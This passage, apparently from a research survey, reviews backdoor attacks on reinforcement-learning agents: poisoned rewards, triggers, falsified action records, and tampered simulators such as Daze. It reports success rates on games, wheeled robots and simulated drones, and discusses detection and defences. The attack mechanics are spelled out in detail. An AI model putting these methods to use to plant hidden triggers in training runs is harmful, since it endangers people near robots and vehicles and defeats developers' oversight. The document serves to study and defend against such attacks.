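Suppose a policy normally returns 100 and loses 80% of its return in 0.5% of flights. The average loss is

$$0.005 \times 0.80 = 0.004,$$

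or 0.4%, so the average return is 99.6. If ordinary flights vary with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 test flights has a standard error of more than 1, which swamps a loss of 0.4. The developers would need more than 3,000 flights before the loss amounted to two standard errors, even if they knew exactly what return to expect.

They would do better to look at the worst flights, because a single return of 20 is obvious among returns near 100. But a batch of 100 flights has a 61% chance of containing no bad flights, and they would need about 600 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

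Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that testers need at least $1/\varepsilon$ episodes to be confident that a policy fails less often than a rate $\varepsilon$. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid robot trained for 300,000 episodes to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They used the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to learn which starting positions were dangerous, and by testing those positions they typically found a fall within 33 episodes. However, they searched only among starting positions that occur in the ordinary task, so their search would miss a failure that requires something the ordinary task never contains.

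An attacker can make a corrupted policy look normal by tying the bad behaviour to a signal that only the attacker supplies. Ordinary tests don't include that signal, so running more of them will not reveal the behaviour.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a patch of pixels in a camera image or an unusual sensor reading. In most research, the attacker picks a single target action, $a^+$, and wants the policy to take it whenever the trigger appears, whatever the consequences.

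Researchers use two main scores. The attack success rate is the share of triggered situations in which the policy takes the attacker's chosen action. The benign return is the true return of the corrupted policy when no trigger is present. If $\pi^+$ is the corrupted policy, $\delta(s)$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added, and $V_{\pi^+}(s_0)$ is the policy's expected return in the unaltered task from the starting state $s_0$, the two scores are

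$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\right], \qquad \text{BR} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_{\pi^+}(s_0)\right].$$

The attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a benign return close to that of an honestly trained policy.

The success rate measures how often the trigger produces the target action, but it is a poor measure of harm. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) calculated it by recording an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to each observation and checking which action the policy would choose. An agent could score 100% on this test even if the target action does no damage. Some studies therefore also report how far the return falls when the trigger is present.

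### Fixed rewards and well-chosen moments

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues carried out what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. The agents played six Atari games from screen images. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the image, then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise.

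The −1 reward for other actions matters as much as the +1 for the target action, because the learning algorithm strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the average value of the state. Leaving later rewards aside, if the agent always took the target action in triggered states and received +1, the state's value would also rise to 1 and the advantage would shrink to zero. If the agent takes the target action half the time and receives −1 otherwise, the average is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others have −1.

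In the strong version of the attack, the attacker arranges this even split by overriding the agent's actions. This requires control of the whole training process, which an outside company hired to train the agent would have. In the weak version, the attacker changes only observations and rewards, which the supplier of a tampered simulator could do.

Both versions needed only 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025%. The corrupted policies took the target action in 99% to 100% of states with the trigger. In Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, Kiourti and colleagues added the trigger to every frame from a random moment until the player lost a life. Under the weak attack, the player lost a life after 26 frames on average. This is roughly the time between two bounces, so the player usually missed the next ball. Without the trigger, the same policy lasted 621 frames, compared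 with 613 for a normally trained one.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, addressed the waste in this method. Stamping frames at regular intervals spends effort on moments when the target action hardly matters, and too many false rewards can harm the agent's ordinary play. Their attacker gives each state an attack value, the loss that the target action would cause there:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a^+).$$

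In the pursuit task described earlier, flying straight was worth 70 and turning left 68, so the attack value of turning left was 2. If there were a wall on the left, the turn would end in a collision worth −100, and its attack value would be 170. The BadRL attacker poisons a state only if the state's attack value ranks near the top of those the attacker has encountered so far.

This brought the share of poisoned training steps down to 0.002% or 0.003%. In a training run as long as Swift's, 0.003% would be 3,000 of 100 million steps, although Cui and colleagues tested only four Atari games. The success rate was 100% in all four, and the trigger cut the score by 76% to 100%. In their comparison, TrojDRL's success rate was 99% in Pong but only 27% in Breakout and 16% in Space Invaders. Without the trigger, BadRL's policies scored 94% to 100% of the normal score.

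The attack's efficiency depends on extensive access. The attacker needs a simulator of the clean task to estimate the Q-values, and in the main version also overrides the agent's actions. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the learning algorithm. But the attacker also tunes the trigger's pixels so that learning the backdoor and learning the game push the network in similar directions. This tuning uses the policy network's gradients, which require far more than black-box access to compute.

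### Rewards that cancel the consequences

TrojDRL and BadRL both use fixed false rewards, $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for the others. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that this can fail. If $c$ is too small, it doesn't outweigh the target action's bad consequences, but if $c$ is large, the agent may change its ordinary behaviour to encounter more triggers.

A later paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), illustrates the first failure with a simple task. At the start, the agent can continue, which earns a reward of 1 at every later step, or quit, which gives no reward and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, continuing is worth 99. If quitting is the target action, fixed rewards make quitting worth $c$ and continuing worth $99 - c$, so the attack fails unless $c$ exceeds 49.5. A larger $\gamma$ would require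 a larger $c$, and no single value of $c$ works for every task.

The opposite failure can occur if the attacker of the pursuit drone adds the trigger to 1% of steps and sets $c$ to 200. A drone that has learned the target action then earns an average of 2 per step from triggers. This outweighs the penalty of 1 for each step of delay, so the drone has a reason to prolong the chase even when no trigger is present, and its developers may notice.

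The SleeperNets attack avoids both problems by adjusting each false reward to the value of what follows. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $V(s')$ is the expected return from the next state. When the learner adds the discounted value of the next state, as the Bellman equation requires, the two value terms cancel. The target action is then worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0, however harmful the target action is. In the example above, continuing would receive a false reward of −99, which wipes out the 99 that it earns later.

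By itself, this change would give the triggered state a very low value, and the agent would learn to avoid the states that lead to it. The attacker also corrects the reward on the step before, so that the earlier state keeps its normal value. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that any optimal policy for the altered task takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values. In practice, the attacker waits for each episode to finish and estimates the values from the rewards that followed.

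SleeperNets changes observations and rewards but not actions, and it needs no separate simulator. But the attacker must be able to alter finished episodes before the learner uses them, which in live training means control over the training process. On six simulated tasks, including merging into motorway traffic, a racing game and driving a small robotic car, the success rate was 100% and the benign return was at least 96.5% of normal. TrojDRL without its control over actions had a success rate of 57% on the motorway task and 73% on the racing game, where its benign return dropped to 27% of normal. The SleeperNets attacker also stopped poisoning whenever the success rate was 100%, which reduced the poisoned share to 0.001% in Breakout.

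In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested different fixed values of the false reward on 38 backdoors across six standard control tasks, and no single value worked for all of them. Raising the value tended to increase the attack success rate and lower the benign return, as the theory predicts.

### When rewards must stay within their range

SleeperNets relies on very large false rewards, and Rathbun, Amato and Oprea acknowledged that a victim who scans for outliers might find them. In *Adversarial Inception*, the same researchers showed that this would be easy. Rewards in the game Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the natural range catches both attacks there without false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would weaken these attacks even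 if nobody were looking for them.

With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the attacker in the example can give quitting a reward of at most 1, while continuing still earns 99 later. Forcing the agent to quit more often during training does not help the attacker, because it gives the agent more experience of quitting without making quitting worth more.

Adversarial Inception gets around the limit by falsifying the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker looks for a step where the agent took a good action, such as continuing. The attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action, in this case quitting, and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far. The learner is then trained on a record in which quitting in a triggered state brought a reward of 1 followed by everything that continuing really earned, 100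 in total. The attacker can also pick steps that turned out badly, add the trigger, leave the wrong action in the record and give it the lowest reward. The attacker tells good steps from bad ones by training its own Q-network on the agent's unaltered experience.

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks while keeping every false reward within the range of rewards seen so far. The table gives the attack success rates on all seven tasks at the higher of two poisoning rates.

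| Task | Steps poisoned | Adversarial Inception | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (game) | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger (game) | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman (game) | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout (game) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (simulated robot) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (computer network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
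| Highway Merge (simulated driving) | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SleeperNets had reached 100% on Highway Merge with unlimited rewards, so the limit nearly eliminated the attack. The limit made no difference on Breakout, because the target action was to do nothing. The player can often do nothing for several frames without losing anything, so even small false rewards were enough. Clipping rewards therefore protects an agent best when a single wrong action does serious harm.

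The benign return under Adversarial Inception was mostly similar to or better than under the other attacks. In Pacman, however, it averaged 457 at the lower poisoning rate, compared with 585 under SleeperNets, though scores varied widely between training runs.

This attack depended more on replacing the recorded actions than on false rewards. When Rathbun and colleagues stopped replacing the actions but kept everything else, the success rate on CAGE-2 fell from about 93% to below 5%. Replacing actions also leaves a trace that reward poisoning does not, because the altered record contradicts what the agent did. A drone team that kept a separate log of motor commands could compare it with the training record.

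### A backdoor planted through rewards alone

All four of these methods add the trigger to observations during training. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoided this step by using rare states that the agent reaches on its own as triggers. Their attacker changes only the stored rewards during training. The trigger for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. For the two-legged Walker2D, it was a head leaning back more than 34 degrees. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by setting the angle in the robot's observation to one of these values, so the attack still requires a second intrusion after deployment.

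The target policy copies a normally trained policy in ordinary states and takes an action that makes the robot fall in triggered ones. The attacker has two competing objectives, to install this policy firmly and to change the rewards as little as possible. The attack combines them in one quantity to minimise:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\Delta(s,a)^2 \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,\,a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}\max\left(0,\; \bar Q(s,a)+\epsilon-\bar Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\right)^2.$$

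Here $\Delta$ is the change to the reward, and $\bar Q$ is the attacker's estimate of the Q-values under the false rewards. The second sum penalises every state in which the target action's value does not exceed that of every other action by at least $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5, another action is worth 5 and the target action is worth 4.8. The target action falls 0.7 short of the required 5.5, and with $\rho = 20$ the penalty is $10 \times 0.7^2 = 4.9$. The attacker can remove this penalty only by changing rewards, which increases the first sum. The method resembles Li and colleagues' attack on the maze agent but uses two neural networks instead of tables.

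In the paper's best-known results, the corrupted policy's return in Hopper was 2.18% lower than a normal policy's without the trigger and 82.31% lower with it. In Walker2D, the losses were 4.59% and 71.27%. The Hopper and Walker2D results come from different values of $\epsilon$, and other values gave worse results.

| $\epsilon$ | Hopper, no trigger | Hopper, trigger | Walker2D, no trigger | Walker2D, trigger |
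|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −22.64% | −72.08% | −9.02% | −63.78% |
| 0.1 | −23.42% | −68.35% | −3.78% | −60.97% |
| 0.25 | −6.72% | −85.01% | −4.59% | −71.27% |
| 0.5 | −2.18% | −82.31% | −25.57% | −84.87% |
| 2.0 | −6.14% | −85.57% | −20.56% | −83.76% |
| 4.0 | −19.36% | −78.50% | −23.91% | −89.16% |

The setting that was best for Hopper reduced Walker2D's ordinary return by a quarter. In Walker2D, a larger $\epsilon$ generally made the trigger more damaging and ordinary walking worse, but in Hopper the smallest values also did a lot of harm without the trigger. An attacker with only one chance to corrupt a training run could not count on choosing a good setting. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that their attacker needs no prior knowledge of the task, but it must first train a normal policy to copy, which requires some way to practise the task.

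They also compared the reward changes with those made by simpler attacks on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The trigger was any cart position more than 0.5 to the right of the centre. They measured the size of a change by its square, for states drawn evenly from the whole range of possible states.

| Attack on CartPole | All states | Triggered states only |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | 1.58 | 1.64 |
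| Fixed penalty for other actions | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| Highest reward for the target action, lowest for others | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Random bonuses and penalties | 3.97 | 9.99 |

Zhang, Lu and colleagues take the new attack's numbers, the lowest in both columns, as evidence that it is stealthier, but the numbers can also be read less favourably. According to the paper, the simpler attacks change rewards only in triggered states, so the high-and-low attack's ratio of 1.99 to 5.00 implies that about 40% of the sampled states were triggered. The new attack's changes must then have averaged roughly 1.5 in the remaining 60%, where the simpler attacks changed nothing. A well-trained agent rarely enters the triggered states, so most of its training data comes from the ordinary ones. An auditor checking that data would find false rewards throughout under the new attack and hardly any under the simpler ones.

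### Combining the methods

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SpecDRL, the newest attack in this line, which combines several of these ideas. It hides the trigger in the directions of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive. Like BadRL, it poisons only influential steps. It finds them using the rewards that followed each step and the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the learner's estimate and the target it is moving towards. Like SleeperNets, it adjusts the false rewards according to later values, but it also limits how far they can shift the overall return. On 12 Atari games, SpecDRL had a success rate of nearly 100% and maintained the agent's ordinary performance. It changes observations as well as rewards, so its results do not show what false rewards could achieve on their own.

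Access is the main practical obstacle for all these attacks. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming unrealistic access to the victim's network, rewards or observations. Its attack targets developers who train their agents alongside policies obtained from outsiders. The outsider's policy corrupts the training data only by taking actions that the environment's rules allow. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack success rate peaked above 90% and the victim's return fell by 80%. The attacker needs less access than in the other studies but must corrupt at least 100 times as much data as TrojDRL.

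### What "stealthy" means

Most of these papers call an attack stealthy if the benign return stays close to normal. That is a weak test, partly because returns are noisy. In Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout experiment, the normally trained policy lasted 723 frames with the trigger and 613 without it, although the trigger should not have affected it. An experiment with that much variation could easily miss a 10% loss in a corrupted policy. In SleeperNets, the benign return on the robotic car was 96.5%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over three training runs.

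Even a perfectly measured return would not show that two policies behave alike, as the drone that always passes the building on the left illustrates. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the corrupted policy to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as a clean one in every state without a trigger. Developers could detect the detour over the courtyard this way if they had a clean policy for comparison. But two clean training runs can also produce different policies, so a difference in behaviour does not prove tampering.

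Small simulated tasks allow a still stricter comparison. Gross and colleagues used formal verification to confirm that several networks took the same action in every state they could reach, but found that some relied on different features of the input. This method covers only the states the policy can reach in the model of the task, so if the model omits the trigger, a clean policy and one with a backdoor can appear identical.

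"Stealthy" can also describe the tampering itself. BadRL alters very few records, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues' method can alter every reward but tries to keep each change small. Cui and colleagues say that their limit on the number of poisoned steps does not guarantee that the attack will survive inspection. If BadRL altered 0.003% of records, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have only a 3% chance of finding an altered one. But a computer can check every record, in which case the rarity of the altered ones offers no protection.

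Small changes are hard to notice only if the auditor does not know what the reward should have been. Swift's reward follows from a formula, so a developer with a clean copy of the reward code and a trustworthy record of the simulated flight could recalculate every reward and find a discrepancy of any size. A small change would be much harder to detect in rewards that come from noisy sensors or human judgement. The CartPole comparison measured the size of the changes but did not test whether a person or program could find them.

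Modern training methods may also change how well these attacks work. *Angel or Demon* (2026) notes that earlier backdoor studies mostly used plain versions of learning algorithms, while current agents routinely include extra measures that keep their networks able to learn. The effect of these measures on backdoors was largely unknown, so the paper examined 14,664 combinations of measures and attacks.

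## Do these attacks work on flight control and real robots?

The highest success rates for backdoors come from Atari games, in which an agent chooses among at most 18 joystick moves and sees a noise-free image of the screen. Flying a drone is harder, and some of the same difficulties also hinder an attacker trying to corrupt the policy that flies it.

Unlike a joystick move, a motor command can take any value in a range, so in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if every number in the command is within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the target is −1 for every number and the agent explores by drawing commands evenly from the whole scale, each number has a 10% chance of being close enough. A four-number command like Swift's would then be close enough in one step out of 10,000, and a six-number command for Half Cheetah,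 the simulated running robot, in one out of a million. Real agents don't explore this evenly, but an agent that almost never tries the target action almost never receives the false reward for it. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues attribute failed attacks on continuous tasks to the rarity of target actions, and consider tampering with the agent's actions crucial in such tasks.

A drone's speed also limits how long a visible trigger can affect it. MonoRace's policy sends 500 commands a second, so even at 28 metres a second the drone moves less than 6 centimetres between commands, and a single wrong command hardly matters. To cause a crash, a trigger would usually have to stay in view for many commands in a row. At that speed, an object that the camera can make out from 14 metres away is in view for only half a second. But a drone cannot simply stop like a wheeled robot, so a short run of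 bad commands may be enough to crash it.

In many designs, the policy chooses how the drone should move, and conventional control software, the autopilot, estimates the drone's position and turns those choices into motor commands. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied a simulated drone of this kind, whose policy chooses a speed and a change of heading ten times a second. An autopilot may smooth out a sudden command, but it would probably follow steady commands that lead into a wall.

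A policy trained in a simulator encounters noisier images and slightly different physics in the real world, and the trigger must still work under those conditions. In their survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022) point out that an attack on a real vehicle must keep working as the light, weather, distance and viewing angle change. It must also work when the vehicle combines several kinds of sensor, some of which the attacker may be unable to influence.

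### False rewards in games and in continuous control

Rathbun and colleagues tried the same attacks on games and on robots that take continuous commands. SleeperNets and TrojDRL plant their backdoors with false rewards, while Daze, the paper's new attack, does not change the rewards. The trigger appeared in 0.3% of training steps in the games and 1% in the other tasks. The table gives attack success rates in simulation, averaged over five training runs.

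| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Daze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (game) | 100% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
| Frogger (game) | 100% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| Pacman (game) | 100% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Breakout (game) | 100% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 3.3% | 20.3% | 92.4% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7.5% | 25.6% | 94.1% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 0.0% | 65.5% | 98.5% |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 99.8% | 65.5% | 92.3% |
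| Waiter (wheeled robot) | 74.5% | 5.4% | 93.2% |

SleeperNets succeeded every time in the games and almost never in Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher. The trigger was hard to miss in those three tasks, because it was an extra number added to the observation only to signal an altered state. The game scores also depended on conditions that favored the attack. SleeperNets used a constant of 5 in its false rewards, which breaks the reward limit that had weakened the attack in an earlier experiment.

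Both reward-based attacks were originally designed for a short list of possible actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous commands by making the false reward depend on the distance between the robot's command and the target. They say they tuned each attack to perform as well as possible, and three of them had invented SleeperNets, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But they had not set out to design the best reward-based attack for continuous control, and they suggest that such an attack may need new ideas.

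In other experiments, false rewards greatly changed the behavior of Hopper, a robot of this kind. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a backdoor, and Xu and Singh used a distance penalty. These results are hard to compare with those in the table because the backdoor study reported lost return instead of a success rate, and the penalty applied to every departure from the target, while the attacks in the table altered only a small share of steps. The low scores in the table are therefore good evidence that two existing attacks work poorly when carried over to continuous commands, but weak evidence that no reward-based backdoor could work there.

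The rarity of the target action explains part of the pattern. The version of TrojDRL that Rathbun and colleagues used overrides some of the agent's actions, so the agent experiences the target action even if it would not have chosen it. This may be why TrojDRL did better than SleeperNets in Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher. It also did a lot of damage to performance on the normal task. Its Half Cheetah agent had a benign return of 604, compared with 1,736 for a normally trained agent.

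In Intersection, where the robot has to drive across a junction, the target action was to accelerate straight ahead. A robot crossing a junction does this anyway, which probably helped SleeperNets reach a 99.8% success rate. But the average benign return fell from 238 to 159, with a standard deviation of 138 between runs, so developers would often have noticed that something was wrong. In Waiter, SleeperNets' success rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which means the attack worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others.

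### Daze and the honest reward

Daze is an attack that a malicious simulator developer could carry out. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two simulators common in robotics, receive a command and return the next state, and the user's own code then computes the reward. The developer therefore cannot see or change the rewards, and does not know what task the user will train a policy for. TrojDRL and SleeperNets would be impossible under these conditions.

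A simulator with Daze usually runs normally, but occasionally it adds the trigger to the observation and checks the agent's next command. If the command is close to the target action, the simulator skips it and returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues from there. Otherwise, the simulator stops carrying out the agent's commands for a while and moves the robot at random, marking the observations so that the agent can detect the loss of control. The further the command was from the target, the longer the random movement lasts. In the main experiments, the number of random steps was eight times the error, so an error of 0.5 led to four steps and the largest possible error, 2, led to 16.

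The user's code computes a correct reward for each of these movements. Suppose the pursuit drone described at the beginning, which loses 1 for every step, trains in a simulator like this, and the target action is turning left. If the drone turns left when it sees the trigger, it stays still for one step and loses 1. If it does anything else, it makes eight random moves, loses about 8, and may end in a collision worth −100. The drone learns to turn left because every other action leads to a lower return in this simulator.

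Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears, and is also optimal in the unaltered simulator. The proof assumes that an optimal policy never acts at random, which is a mild assumption for robots, and especially for drones.

Like the dynamics attacks on the four-state chain, Daze changes the value of what follows an action. It leaves the simulated physics intact and only keeps the movement from matching the command. Clipping the rewards would not stop it. Recalculating them with a clean copy of the reward code would not reveal it, because the rewards are already correct. Rathbun and colleagues consider reward poisoning much easier to detect for this reason. They also note that engineers often add random disturbances to a simulator to prepare a policy for the real world, and an attacker could hide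 the random movements among them.

Without the trigger, the corrupted robots performed close to normally. Compared with a clean policy, the return was 6% lower in Half Cheetah and 11% lower in Waiter, but slightly higher in Hopper. Daze also worked when the victim used a different learning algorithm. With TD3, the success rate was at least 99.5% in Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher. With deep Q-learning, it was 95% or more in Q\*bert but only 74% in Breakout, or 90% when the trigger appeared more often.

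The length of the random movement mattered more than the frequency of the trigger. In Hopper, the attack's success rate was between 25% and 40% when the number of random steps equalled the error, and reached 98% when the number was 16 times the error. Showing the trigger too often lowered the success rate. When the number of random steps was four times the error, the rate fell from 89% to 55% as the share of triggered steps rose from 0.5% to 2%.

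Daze altered more of the training than the other attacks did. In Half Cheetah, 1% of steps contained triggers and another 2% were random movement. Rathbun and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the other attacks a larger share of triggered steps, but found that this did not improve their performance and often lowered the benign return.

The Daze experiments did not include a drone, and the attack's settings might need to be very different there. Sixteen random commands last 1.6 seconds for a policy that acts ten times a second, which is long enough to hit something, but only 0.032 seconds for a policy that commands the motors 500 times a second. Random commands that brief would largely cancel out and might barely affect the drone, so an attacker would have to make the random movement last much longer, which would also make it easier to notice.

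### Trials on wheeled robots

Rathbun and colleagues transferred policies corrupted by Daze to two kinds of real robot. In the Intersection task, a Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot, had to wait for a second one to clear a junction before crossing. In the Waiter task, a larger Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. Both policies took input from a depth camera, which measures distances. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling in front of the robot.

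The Turtlebot2 waited and crossed safely without the foam, but drove forward and hit the other robot when the foam was in view. In one recorded run, it had already begun to stop but drove on when the trigger came into view. The Fetch robot delivered the ball when the trigger was absent. When the trigger was present, it spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. According to Rathbun and colleagues, these were the first backdoors in reinforcement learning to cause harmful behaviour in real robots.

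The paper gives no success rate for the real robots, only videos and the speeds measured in two runs per task, one with the trigger and one without. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulation, although the paper lists the two tasks under real-world environments. Neither SleeperNets nor TrojDRL was tested on the robots, so the trials provide no evidence about false rewards on hardware.

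The conditions also favoured transfer from simulation to the real robots. Rathbun and colleagues made the simulated and real rooms nearly identical, with flat walls that hid the background, and varied the trigger's size and position during training. The real camera images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this had little effect on the robots' behaviour.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does report success rates, from trials on another small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. Huang and colleagues corrupted a policy that used a camera image and 36 distance measurements from a laser scanner to steer the robot to a goal without hitting obstacles. The attacker could change the image by putting a printed patch on the floor but could not change the laser readings, so the same patch appeared alongside different readings on every drive. To make the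 backdoor reliable, the researchers trained it with many variants of the patch, produced by an image-generating network.

Huang and colleagues' method adds patches to the 5% of training images that matter most for learning, then adjusts the policy's weights directly until those images produce the target command, such as a sharp right turn. It does not use false rewards. They explicitly say that the attacker cannot change the reward function and can manipulate only a small fraction of the training data, but adjusting the weights directly requires control over the training program.

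| Method | Reached the goal without the patch | Target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | – |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |

These results come from the real robot and a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation. With a related algorithm, the new method's success rate was 76.3% and SleeperNets' was 11.9%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, their method's success rate dropped from 83.5% to 43.4%. This supports their view that a fixed trigger is unreliable when other sensor readings vary.

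It is unclear whether the last three rows are the first measurements of reward-based backdoors on hardware, because Huang and colleagues do not say how they implemented the older methods' false rewards, or whether they used any. They also describe SleeperNets as a backdoor in the network's internal representations, although its distinctive feature is how it calculates false rewards. The comparison shows that a backdoor with a near-perfect score in a game can be unreliable on a robot, but it does not show how much of the loss of reliability has to do with rewards.

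All three robots were also much easier to attack than a racing drone would be. They drove on flat floors in prepared rooms, and the TurtleBot3's top speed was 0.22 metres a second, less than a hundredth of MonoRace's. A patch on the floor can stay in view of a robot this slow for several seconds.

### Corrupted rewards for vehicles and drones

The most direct test of false rewards on a vehicle that steers by camera took place in a simulator. Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir trained a small self-driving car to follow a lane in the simulated version of Duckietown, a platform for teaching and research in robotics. When they tampered with the rewards during training, the car learned to drive against the direction of the road. In a separate attack, they slightly altered the camera images instead of the rewards, which made the car drive in circles. Duckietown's summary of the work does not include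 the number of rewards they changed or the attack's success rate. They left tests on the real car to future work.

No one appears to have published a flight test of a drone policy trained on corrupted rewards. There also seems to be no simulation study that corrupted a single drone's rewards while it learned to navigate, follow a target or land, and then measured how it flew. The closest work on drones is about how a group of them divides computing tasks, not flight control.

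One can still work out where the reward of a flying drone would be vulnerable. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained a simulated quadcopter to fly to a goal with the reward

$$r_t = R\,e^{-\lambda \lVert p_t - g_t \rVert} - w_1 \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert - w_2\,\theta_t - w_3 \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $p_t$ is the drone's position, $g_t$ the goal, $\theta_t$ the drone's tilt and $a_t$ its command. The first term is largest at the goal. The other three discourage large movements, tilting and abrupt changes of command, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how strongly.

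Suppose the first term is worth 1 per step at the goal and practically nothing 20 metres away, and that the drone would have 100 steps left after arriving. Ignoring tilt, changes of command and discounting, the flight gains about 100 in reward and loses $20w_1$. If an attacker raised $w_1$ above 5, the drone would get more reward by hovering where it is. Raising $w_2$ would penalise tilting more heavily. A quadcopter has to tilt to accelerate sideways, so with a large enough penalty it would probably fly normally in calm air but react too slowly to an obstacle or a gust. These are predictions about the best policy for an altered reward, and Dash and colleagues did not test them.

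### False sensor readings and altered commands

Researchers have studied attacks on drone policies already in use much more than attacks that corrupt rewards during training. In their survey, Wu and colleagues divide attacks into those on observations, actions, rewards and models. Nearly all the experiments on learned flight controllers test attacks on observations or actions.

Jung and colleagues used false GPS signals against a policy that steers around obstacles. The policy combines a depth image with the distance and direction to its target, which it calculates from the autopilot's estimate of its position. Autopilots reject position readings that differ too much from the predicted position, so an attacker has to shift the estimate gradually. In a simulation of PX4, a widely used autopilot, Jung and colleagues shifted the estimate by about 1 metre a second without the autopilot rejecting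 the false readings.

Jung and colleagues then applied shifts of that size directly to the policy's input in a different simulator. The drone hit an obstacle 100 metres ahead, whether its target was directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to the side. It did not hit the obstacle when its position readings were correct. They did not connect the two simulations or fly a real drone, and they report individual flights, not a collision rate. The attacker would also need to track the drone's true position from outside, for example by radar.

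Dash and colleagues simulated attacks on five of a quadcopter's sensors and trained a policy, ARMOR, to withstand them. They first trained it with a network that received data on which sensor was under attack and how strong the attack was, and produced an internal description of the drone's state. A second network then learned to produce the same description from the drone's last 200 sensor-based state estimates, without data about the attack. An ordinary learned policy crashed on every flight when the GPS or the gyroscope gave false readings. ARMOR never crashed and completed between 83% and 94% of its missions, depending on which sensor was attacked. It did worse against unfamiliar attacks, completing 60% of missions under gyroscope attacks after training with GPS attacks only.

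In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated an attacker who changes a drone's commands after the policy issues them, for example by overwriting them in the onboard computer's memory. ASGARD places a small additional network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor uses the drone's recent movements to estimate which command the policy issued, and corrects the command it receives if necessary. The table shows the share of missions that each controller completed.

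| Altered command | Ordinary policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward and backward) | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll (sideways) | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust (up and down) | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

These experiments give some idea of the harm a corrupted policy could do. A drone that receives wrong pitch or roll commands for long enough usually fails its mission, whether the commands come from an intruder or from a policy that learned them. Both ARMOR and ASGARD learned in a simulation environment built on PyBullet, one of the simulators that Rathbun and colleagues name as a possible route for the Daze attack.

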